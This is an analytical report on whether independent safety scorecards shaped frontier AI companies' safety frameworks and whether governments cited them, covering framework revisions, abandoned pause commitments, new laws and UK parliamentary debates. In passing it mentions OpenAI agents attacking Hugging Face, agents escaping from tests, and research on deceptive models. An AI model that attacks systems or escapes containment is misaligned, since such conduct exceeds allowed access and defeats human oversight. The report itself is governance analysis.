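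The Midas Project could also test the effect of grades with an experiment. It could put the eight signatories without a full framework in random order and publish a fresh assessment of one company every two months. If companies tended to publish frameworks soon after their own assessments rather than at the same time as the others, a new law or summit could not explain the pattern. With only eight companies, the experiment would detect a large effect but probably miss a small one. It would also take well over a year, and by then new laws might have forced some of the eight to publish.

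## Whether companies revised their frameworks in response to grades

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised or added to their frameworks since SaferAI published the first ratings in October 2024. If grades influenced those revisions, later scores should have risen, especially for the companies with the lowest first scores, and the revised frameworks should include changes the graders had asked for.

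### Scores over three editions

The Future of Life Institute has scored the same seven companies in each of the last three editions of its index, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
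| Average of the top three | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 | +0.15 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Average of the other four | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.83 | +0.01 |

The top three companies' scores averaged 2.17, 2.35 and 2.32 in the three editions, and the other four companies' scores averaged 0.82, 1.10 and 0.83.

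In Chatterji and Toffel's study of polluters, poorly rated firms improved more than the others. The four low-graded AI companies had narrowed the gap with the higher-graded group by December 2025, but it had widened again by July 2026. Over the whole year, the gap grew from 1.35 points to 1.49.

That result depends heavily on xAI. The other three low-graded companies gained 0.21 points on average, slightly more than the top three did. Most of xAI's fall came after December, when its grades for governance and information sharing dropped. It also stopped answering the institute's survey in 2026. With only four companies in the group, one company's drop can determine whether low grades seem to work.

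The comparison is also rough because the institute kept changing its indicators and reviewers. After July 2025 it dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added four indicators, including one on the Seoul commitments and one on whether a company had signed the EU's code of practice. The panel grew from six reviewers to eight. The July 2026 edition added two more indicators, and the panel changed again.

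### Grades for the frameworks alone

Safety frameworks are only one of the six domains averaged into an overall score, so the grades for that domain are more relevant here. The table shows which version of each framework was current when the institute collected its evidence.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (version 2.2) | C+ (version 2.2) | B- (version 3.2, plus a compliance document) |
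| OpenAI | C (version 2) | C+ (version 2) | C+ (version 2) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (version 2.0) | C+ (version 3.0) | C (version 3.1) |
| Meta | D+ (first framework) | D+ (version 1.1) | C- (second framework added) |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) went from a C to a C+ without any change to its text. The company issued it on 15 April 2025, and the institute still listed it as current in July 2026. Anthropic's policy also went from C to C+ between July and December 2025 without any revision. The grading procedure had changed in the meantime. SaferAI analysed the frameworks for the July edition, and from December the panel scored them itself using SaferAI's indicators.

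A grade can therefore rise one step when a company has done nothing. OpenAI's grade stayed the same after December, which suggests that the marking had become steadier, so the small, one-step rises for Meta and Anthropic in July 2026 probably reflect their new documents.

Google DeepMind's grade rose three steps in December 2025, after the company published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September. But Stelling and colleagues compared that version with its predecessor line by line, found it weaker in five respects, and lowered its scores on the affected criteria. Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three councils that reviewed decisions with a reference to the "appropriate governance function". It had also weakened its promise about the safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, from "will be updated" after release to "may be updated if deemed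 necessary". And it had removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

One grader's marks rose after this revision and the other's fell. Part of the rise came from the change in procedure, and the institute's reviewers may have valued the new version's wider coverage, which included harmful manipulation. Even so, a company trying to please its graders would have learned little from the two grades about what to do next.

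SaferAI's scores also fell after its first round. Anthropic went from 2.2 out of 5 (44%) in October 2024 to 34% under the later system. The drop is almost no evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because SaferAI had changed what it scored in between.

### What the graders asked for, and what they got

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 advice to these four companies was mostly about whistleblowing, testing and research. The institute first made specific requests about their frameworks in its December 2025 edition, so only documents published after that can show a response to those requests.

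#### Anthropic

The institute asked Anthropic to replace loosely defined criteria with numerical thresholds tied to particular risks. Anthropic rewrote its policy twelve weeks later and largely did the opposite. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels, which were sets of safeguards required once a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer specifies safeguards for future models in advance. Anthropic wrote that developers should instead make a strong argument that their models are safe, and that it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

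The exception is the threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic and its graders disagreed about numerical rules even before this. In October 2024, thirteen days after SaferAI's first ratings, Anthropic published a new version of its policy that removed several of these rules, including a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support such precise figures. The revision was too large to have been made in response to the ratings in thirteen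 days, and it went against what SaferAI wanted.

Anthropic did more to meet the institute's other request, for credible and uncensored outside evaluators. The February 2026 version of its framework introduced regular risk reports and a procedure for outside experts to review them. Reviewers see a nearly complete copy of the report, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to approve reviewers and request a review.

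This is the closest match between a grader's advice and a later revision at any of the four companies. But a review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the report heavily. On the day it released the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described the risk reports as an extension of a report it had produced in May 2025, before the institute gave this advice. The grade is therefore less likely to have been the source of the idea, though it may have helped.

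#### OpenAI

The institute asked OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to define clearly when safeguards apply. OpenAI left its Preparedness Framework unchanged, but on 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which divides four kinds of risk into tiers and has a section on reporting serious incidents to outside bodies. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. The institute's July grading sheet lists only the Preparedness Framework, although the new document came out six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

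OpenAI's earlier revision, in April 2025, came four months after the first edition of the index. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it aimed for a sharper focus on specific risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance on testing. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought the new version dealt much better with misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, which the old one had covered in one "extremely frustrating" sentence. He also thought it wasn't much of a commitment, because it did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Stelling and colleagues noted that the new version no longer included the earlier framework's team for spotting new kinds of risk. By late 2025, all twelve companies scored 10% or less on looking for unknown risks.

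In July 2026 the institute asked OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. A month later OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The institute wanted this sort of openness, but this was one announcement rather than a change to the framework, and OpenAI did not mention the index as a reason.

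#### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind received requests to make its framework's thresholds measurable, clarify lines of authority, and set cyber thresholds that account for the number of attacks a model makes possible. It released version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, all the thresholds were still qualitative, the single threshold for severe cyber risk was based on how much a model helps an attacker, and it was still unclear who could halt a release. The company's grade fell from C+ to C.

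Meta provides the strongest evidence that companies revised their frameworks in response to grades. In December 2025 the institute complained that Meta's trigger for safeguards was too high and that nobody clearly had the authority to act on it. Under Meta's new Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk makes that decision, and the director is responsible for carrying out risk assessments. SaferAI had also criticised companies for having no senior person in charge of AI risk, and the median score on that criterion was 0%.

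The new framework also seems to have lowered the threshold. Stelling and colleagues quoted the earlier one as applying only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, while the new one rates a model's risk as high if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta did not adopt the institute's proposal for an oversight body with real power. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework gives it no stated power over releases.

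### The end of the pause commitments

Every signatory promised in Seoul that its framework would include a pause commitment. Anthropic's was the best known. GovAI describes the original 2023 version as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

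The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 made the commitment depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay a model able to automate AI research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise applies if one serious competitor is careless. Five weeks later Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other situations, and called this mostly a clarification.

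Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff is one explanation for the change. Anthropic also said publicly that the thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, partly because newer models become available before such studies finish. One company acting alone might also be unable to provide some of the security the old policy seemed to require, since a report by the RAND research institute had called the highest level "currently not possible".

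Anthropic considered defining the next safeguards loosely enough that it could comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. A company concerned mainly with its grade might well have used the loose definitions and formally kept its pause commitment.

The other three companies had moved in the same direction, some of them earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards in response to other developers' releases, provided that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it acknowledges the change publicly and its safeguards remain more protective than its rivals'. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework let the company take comparisons with competitors into account when deciding whether to release a model, and the institute considers the company's earlier pause commitments void in practice. The institute reported in July 2026 that Meta had also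 backslid.

The companies made these changes while under independent review, and the graders noticed. SaferAI had wanted firm commitments since 2024, and its researchers wrote that explicit limits make it easier to see when a company lowers its standards. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its revision at length, which Google DeepMind had not done. The Seoul text includes a promise to publish the reasons for changes, which Anthropic kept, but it is harder to argue that Anthropic kept the promise about pausing.

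### Why Anthropic's grade went up anyway

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the institute raised the company's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B-. No company had received a higher grade in that domain in the previous two editions. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The domain's four indicators cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. None is devoted to pausing. Anthropic's new policy offered more on other subjects, including risk reports, outside review and a larger role for the trust. The institute also graded it alongside Anthropic's compliance document for California's law, which also covers hacking and manipulation.

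The institute gave Anthropic some credit for things that were not new. It called the company's annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures a positive change from previous commitments, but Stelling and colleagues had already given the earlier policy 75% for the same review. They had also given it 75% for having an executive responsible for the policy, which the institute's reviewers praised too.

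Some reviewers may still have marked Anthropic down for retreating from its pause commitment but up by more for everything else, so that it would have got a B had it kept the commitment. Outsiders cannot check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. But Anthropic's competitors could see that its grade rose despite any such penalty.

The scoring method also gives companies little incentive to keep their pause commitments. The overall score is an average of six domains, so a company that lost a whole letter grade for its framework would lose only about 0.17 points overall. Pausing a leading model for even a few months would hurt the company far more. Graders who want to protect pause commitments could score them separately or cap the frameworks grade of any company that withdraws one. The cap would at least prevent a company from making up for the lost points with better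 documentation.

### The laws on frameworks

While the institute was grading these companies, governments began to regulate what their frameworks contain.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires of a framework |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary, but a way to comply with binding rules) | Rules apply from August 2025; enforcement possible from August 2026 | Four named risks, measurable thresholds, safeguards, release decisions based on acceptable risk, named responsibilities and oversight |
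| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework covering thresholds, safeguards, reviews before release or extensive internal use, and internal governance |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as SB 53 |

An Illinois law, SB 315, adds an annual independent audit.

The revisions fit these dates better than they fit the dates of the grades. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 about seven weeks after the EU's rules began to apply. Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published new documents between early April and late May 2026, in the four months before the European Commission could start enforcement. By then, the most recent grades were at least eighteen weeks old. Anthropic's February rewrite is the exception, because a separate document already covered the company's legal obligations.

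The wording of the new documents also suggests that the companies were responding to the EU. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover the same four, although the company's Preparedness Framework tracks only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's compliance document also has those four categories. Google DeepMind now states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which closely matches the code's requirement.

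Meta had not signed the code by late 2025, and its framework has no category for manipulation. But the framework gives Meta's new director of risk enough "human, financial, and computational resources", the same three kinds the code lists, so someone at Meta had evidently read the code. The change that looked most like a response to a grader may therefore have come from the EU's code.

It helps to separate the graders' requests that a law or code also made from those that only the graders made.

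| Company | Request from December 2025 | Also in a law or the code? | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Numerical thresholds | Yes, measurable ones (EU) | Mostly the reverse |
| Anthropic | Independent, uncensored evaluators | Partly (Illinois audits) | Partly adopted |
| OpenAI | Measurable thresholds | Yes (EU) | Main framework unchanged; tiers in a separate legal document |
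| Google DeepMind | Measurable thresholds | Yes (EU) | Not adopted |
| Google DeepMind | Clear lines of authority | Yes (EU and California) | Not adopted |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber thresholds based on volume | No | Not adopted |
| Meta | Clear authority over releases | Yes (EU and California) | Adopted |
| Meta | An oversight body with real power | Partly (EU) | Not adopted |

Companies did not act on the only request with no legal counterpart, and the request they most clearly met had two. But eight requests are too few to prove much, and companies also did not do several things that the code asks for. The legal texts seem to have been more effective at getting companies to write new documents, with new headings and job titles, than at getting them to set the measurable thresholds that both the EU and the graders wanted.

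The laws grew partly out of the companies' own policies, so they are not an entirely separate cause. Anthropic believes that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within months, and that these voluntary policies helped inform the laws in California, New York and the EU. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the regulation. A company that revises its framework to meet one of these laws is partly meeting a standard that it or a rival proposed.

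### What the companies cite

OpenAI published its new framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its policy that it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate documents, and it names all three sets of rules in its post on the February rewrite. xAI also names the relevant laws in the two latest versions of its framework, which were written for them.

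None of these companies mentions a scorecard. Anthropic's changelog is the most complete record, listing every version from September 2023 to July 2026 with reasons for most of the changes. Those reasons include tests that took too much of its teams' time, unclear thresholds and further internal discussion, but no grades or graders' criticism. The institute's own long summaries of the Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks do not mention any reference to its index either, though it would have had good reason to point one out.

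This silence does not prove that the graders had no influence. But Anthropic publicly admitted that its old thresholds did not work, that its tests were inconclusive and that it could not meet some of its own standards. Admitting that an outside group had made a good point would have been much less embarrassing.

### Evidence that would settle it

The next revisions will be a better test, because the July 2026 edition of the index made several requests that none of these laws makes. It asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy on 8 July, one day after the index came out, which was too soon to be a response. If either company made the requested change within a few months, the grade would be a more plausible cause than any law in the table. Dated drafts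 would be stronger evidence, especially if a grader's suggestion appeared in one soon after the index was published, with a note of its source.

Revisions by companies that these laws barely affect would also be informative. Magic, a small American developer with a framework from 2024, is probably not large enough to fall under the main requirements of SB 53. If it revised its framework in line with SaferAI's suggestions, the change would be hard to attribute to legal compliance.

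SaferAI could also run an experiment in its next round by publishing a random half of its suggested improvements, of which there were 780 last time, and holding back the rest for a year. New laws and competition would affect both halves equally, so any difference in how many the companies adopted would be due to publication. If companies adopted 5% of the unpublished suggestions and 10% of the published ones, a sample of this size would probably show the difference. Companies could guess some of the missing suggestions from the published criteria, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. SaferAI might also reasonably refuse to withhold advice that it thinks would make AI safer.

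## Whether summit hosts and ministers used the grades

The companies made their Seoul promises to governments, so the governments that hosted the summits were well placed to ask whether the companies had kept them. A host could have used a scorecard to name the companies that failed, to press one of them in private or to decide which companies to work with. No minister from the UK, South Korea, France or India appears to have cited one in the records most likely to contain a citation. The UK records are written answers, debates in both Houses of Parliament, ministers' letters and committee papers from July 2025 to November 2026. The records for the other three countries are mostly summit documents, ministers' announcements and press coverage in English.

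The lack of public citations is weak evidence that officials didn't use the grades. Officials read many things they never cite, private pressure leaves no public trace, and Korean and French ministers answer to parliaments that keep their records in other languages. The lack of a citation is stronger evidence when someone was already accusing companies of breaking their promises and could have supported the accusation by quoting a newly published scorecard, as happened several times in the UK.

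### Google's late safety report

The accusation that got furthest in British politics concerned Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, said it beat rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins", and published nothing about its safety. Companies usually report their safety tests in a document called a model card. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental", though Google had already run the tests. By then Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME.

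Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that Google seemed to have broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, that did not mention external testers. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that mentioned external testers but did not name them.

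Google had kept one of the signatories' promises, to publish a safety framework, before the Seoul summit opened. The dispute was over two others, to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants companies to stop developing the most powerful AI for now, argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had violated the spirit of the first of these and explicitly violated the second, because it would not tell reporters whether any government had tested the model.

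Neither passage sets a deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google could argue that it had been slow rather than in breach. That is harder to argue about the second promise, because in April Google declined to answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and PauseAI found that none of the reports Google published up to June named the testers.

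### What ministers answered

On 24 June 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She added that the AI Security Institute was already talking to all the major developers about how they were implementing their safety frameworks. The full exchange is in *Google* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

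Two more questions followed that day. One was what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark's reply of 7 July, also on Parallel Parliament, repeated her first answer word for word and gave no assessment. The other was what the government was doing to ensure that all the signatories kept their promises. Clark's reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used the same text without the paragraph about Google, and the only steps it mentioned were the institute's discussions.

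These answers are better evidence than a speech that omits the subject, because the MPs had asked for an assessment. Either the government had not made one or it did not want to publish it. The Midas Project had published its grades nineteen weeks earlier, but Clark did not mention them.

Her paragraph about Google praised the company's recent framework, which covered the risk that a model might deceive people, and its plans to publish safety cases. Ten days after the second answer, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a D+ for its safety framework. In September the company weakened its promise to update a safety case after a model's release.

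The Lords discussed the subject again on 21 July, four days after the second AI Safety Index and SaferAI's second round. Viscount Colville, an independent peer, asked whether Google's conduct strengthened the case for putting safety testing into law. He said Google had made its promise at the Bletchley summit and described it as a ban on releasing a model without a safety card, which is firmer than the Seoul text. The science minister, Lord Vallance, talked about the AI Security Institute's work and promised that the government would be "very vigilant", but he did not say whether Google had kept its word, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Neither mentioned the new grades, although the Future of Life Institute had announced its index under a headline about Google DeepMind falling behind OpenAI.

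### The letter from 60 lawmakers

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter, signed by 60 lawmakers, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) demands that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports on future models, and state for each model which governments and independent groups had tested it and when. The demand for a timetable implies that the Seoul text did not include one.

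The letter's page now lists 63 signatories. Fourteen are MPs, 22 sit in the Lords, and the other 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include Viscount Colville and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies had also appeared to break their promises, and that the group had picked Google, whose DeepMind unit has its headquarters in London, because of its proximity.

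Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones, and that the AI Security Institute and other outside groups had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google did not offer a new definition of deployment or a timetable in the statement.

But Google did give TIME information it had declined to give Fortune in April. It named three of its outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after releasing it. Google had therefore answered one of the letter's three demands, at least for this model, because of either the letter itself or the questions it prompted from the reporter.

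That answer also makes Clark's replies look worse. The institute was part of her department and must have known when it received Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the department could have answered much of the question about outside testing without anyone's grades. Late sharing did not itself breach the Seoul text, which lets companies choose whether to involve governments, but Clark could at least have told MPs what had happened.

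PauseAI built its case from release dates, press reports and Google's own documents. It did not use the D+ from six weeks earlier, and the articles in TIME and Fortune did not mention it either. A campaigner had little reason to cite the grade, because anyone can check that Google released a particular model on a particular day with no safety report, while people can dispute a D+ by questioning the grader's criteria.

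### Debates in Parliament

Parliamentarians often accused companies of breaking their promises, or complained that the promises were voluntary. The table lists four debates and question sessions, and one committee letter, in which they did so. Nobody on either side cited a scorecard in any of them.

| Date | Occasion | Who raised the promises | Time since the latest scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | Question in the Lords | Viscount Colville, about Google | 4 days |
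| 10 December 2025 | Commons debate on AI safety | Anneliese Dodds, about international agreements | 8 days |
| January 2026 | Lords debate on AI risks | A peer who called voluntary approaches a failure | About a month |
| 3 February 2026 | Question in the Lords | A peer who said that companies had repeatedly broken safety pledges | About two months |
| 4 September 2026 | Letter from a Commons committee | Chi Onwurah, its chair | About two months |

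The December debate is the best test because AI safety was its only subject and it took place eight days after the Future of Life Institute published its third index. It was held in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened it, complained that the AI Security Institute depended on companies' goodwill. Dodds, a Labour MP, said that she had put written questions to the government about companies' compliance, and told the minister that she did not "completely agree" with the government that AI companies were "conforming with international agreements". Her wording implies that the government had by then defended the companies' record, which Clark had not quite done in the July answers.

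Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied to her by name on new legislation, chatbots and the use of AI for sign language, but did not respond on the agreements. He was short of time and refused an intervention near the end, so he may have left them out for lack of time rather than to avoid them. The rest of his speech dealt with investment, existing laws, the institute's tests of more than 30 models, and Britain's work with the G7, the OECD and the UN. The debate is on Westminster Brief, another site that republishes the official record.

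MPs in that debate drew on outside research, quoting a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Apollo Research's experiments on deceptive models, and the Molly Rose Foundation's work on chatbots and children. A grade for Google or OpenAI, newly published that month, would have supported Dodds's argument. She may not have known about it, or she may have thought a minister would easily dismiss it.

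Part of the explanation may be who briefs the speakers. Mohamed thanked Miller and a colleague at PauseAI for helping him prepare, and urged other MPs to read PauseAI's briefing. In the January debate, Lord Fairfax thanked another campaign group, ControlAI, for the same kind of help, and a second peer drew on its briefings. Both groups want binding limits on the most powerful AI. Campaigners with that aim would rather talk about extinction or a specific broken promise than about how companies rank. If graders want ministers to hear their grades, they may need to brief MPs themselves or persuade campaigners to cite the grades.

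In the January debate, the minister who replied also listed Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which he said would secure access to their models and give Britain some influence over how they developed (Westminster Brief, *AI Systems Risks*). He did not distinguish between Anthropic and Cohere, although a month earlier SaferAI had given Anthropic's safety framework the highest of twelve scores and Cohere's the lowest.

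On 3 February a peer told the Lords that leading companies had "repeatedly made safety pledges they have then failed to keep" and asked when regulation would come. The minister answered that existing regulators would enforce the government's principles and that the government would legislate where necessary, but did not address the broken pledges (Westminster Brief, 2026). Narayan answered similarly in the Commons on 20 May, when an MP asked him whether relying on voluntary commitments was still enough. He began with the laws that apply where people use AI and with new powers over chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

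### The committee's letter and the missing reply

On 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Onwurah wrote to Narayan on behalf of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government believed that companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" or was considering new legal requirements, and how confident it was in the companies' tests before release. She did not mention any grade, although the fourth AI Safety Index had appeared two months before.

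Onwurah wanted an answer by 18 September. Her letter had also challenged a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research funder whose chair had just taken a job with Anthropic. The chair resigned two days after she wrote. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied on the due date but only about ARIA, and promised that the AI minister would "respond separately" on safety. No such response seems to have appeared.

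Narayan (2026) did write to a different committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, on 23 September, saying that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not say whether the voluntary promises had worked.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further than any minister. On 13 October it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that led them to leave, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), presents the inquiry as a response to whistleblowers, resignations and warnings from security officials.

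The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks later. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for advanced AI, and graders have been asking companies to fix several of the same problems. One is the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, which SaferAI has criticised in companies' frameworks since its first ratings. Another is weak protection for whistleblowers, which the Future of Life Institute regularly complains about. The report also lists as a gap that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.

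The overlap could mean that the graders had some influence on the committee, but it is weak evidence. The committee had heard whistleblowers in person, and its summary refers to agents escaping from tests rather than to any company's grades. Scorecards are also a poor way to verify companies' claims, because most graders work from what companies publish. A committee that wanted those claims checked would look to a body with legal access to the models, and this one recommended new legislation.

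### Why a British minister might avoid the grades

The government's AI Security Institute tests models and talks to the companies about their frameworks, so a minister who wanted to know how Google was doing could ask the institute's staff instead of reading an index.

The institute also depends on the companies' cooperation. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan told an MP in October 2025 that the institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. The business committee warned that this does not guarantee access to a model before its release. A minister who publicly marked a company down could lose that access.

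Finally, criticising companies for breaking voluntary promises would raise the question of why the promises were still voluntary. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a Commons Library briefing from October 2026, that the government had not introduced that legislation or yet used the new powers over AI that Parliament had given it.

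All of this is inference from the government's position. No minister has explained why the government does not discuss the scorecards. Officials could still have used them privately. For example, someone from the institute could have shown a company its grade in a meeting.

### South Korea

South Korea co-hosted the summit at which the companies signed. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, announced that leading developers would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. It also announced that governments would work with companies, academics and civil society groups to develop proposals about severe risks for discussion before then. Officials who had taken that task seriously would have had an obvious use for an independent tally of compliance.

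The summit's declarations could not have drawn on compliance grades, since AI Lab Watch was the only scorecard that existed at the time. But the Korean government had a particular reason to follow up later, because two signatories, Naver and Samsung, were Korean. Naver published a framework within weeks. Samsung's covered only AI running on its devices, so a Korean minister could have asked the company to cover its other AI.

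English-language sources show no sign that a Korean minister used the grades. Korean ministers kept a role in the summits. Bae Kyunghoon, the science minister, co-chaired a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI in Delhi on 20 February 2026, a year after the promise fell due. The co-chairs' summary, GPAI (2026), opens with the partnership's mission of promoting growth and "human-centric" AI. A conversation between the ministry and Samsung would more probably appear in Korean records, or in none, so the public record is less informative about South Korea than about any other host.

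### France

France had the clearest duty to check whether companies had kept their Seoul promise, because its own summit was the deadline. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul among the subjects of a "Trust in AI" track, which was meant to improve on what governments had set up at Bletchley and Seoul. But the hosts do not seem to have published a list of the companies that had delivered a framework, or to have named any that had not.

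The AI Action Summit's main text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens with the public interest and the digital divide. The Deccan Herald column *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* criticized the statement for dealing more with economic opportunity than with advancing what the earlier summits had established. Emmanuel Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment in AI.

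The tracker's grades came out too late for the summit, but the French government could have used the October ratings from SaferAI, a French organisation, or the first AI Safety Index. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, had scored badly in the October ratings and had not published a framework. This was awkward for the hosts, because any official list of companies that missed the deadline would have included Mistral in the week when Macron was promoting French AI to the world.

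The lapsed promises were apparently not among the UK's reasons for declining to sign the Paris statement. Baroness Twycross, a government minister in the Lords, explained the decision to another peer on 24 July 2025, a week after two new scorecards came out. Twycross (2025) wrote that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. She did not mention the Seoul commitments, which the UK had announced with South Korea, or that some companies had failed to meet them by the Paris summit.

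### India

India inherited the promise with less of a stake in it than the other three. Its leader was not among those who agreed to the Seoul Declaration (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and no Indian company had signed the Seoul commitments.

The Indian government obtained new promises on other subjects instead of reviewing the old ones. On 19 February 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (ThePrint, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026). The companies promised to help governments understand how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs and other matters, and to test how well models work in different languages and cultural settings.

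telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI among the signatories. The five American companies had all signed in Seoul. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the new promises "a pair of safety commitments", but neither concerns severe risks, thresholds or when to stop, so a company could keep both without having a safety framework.

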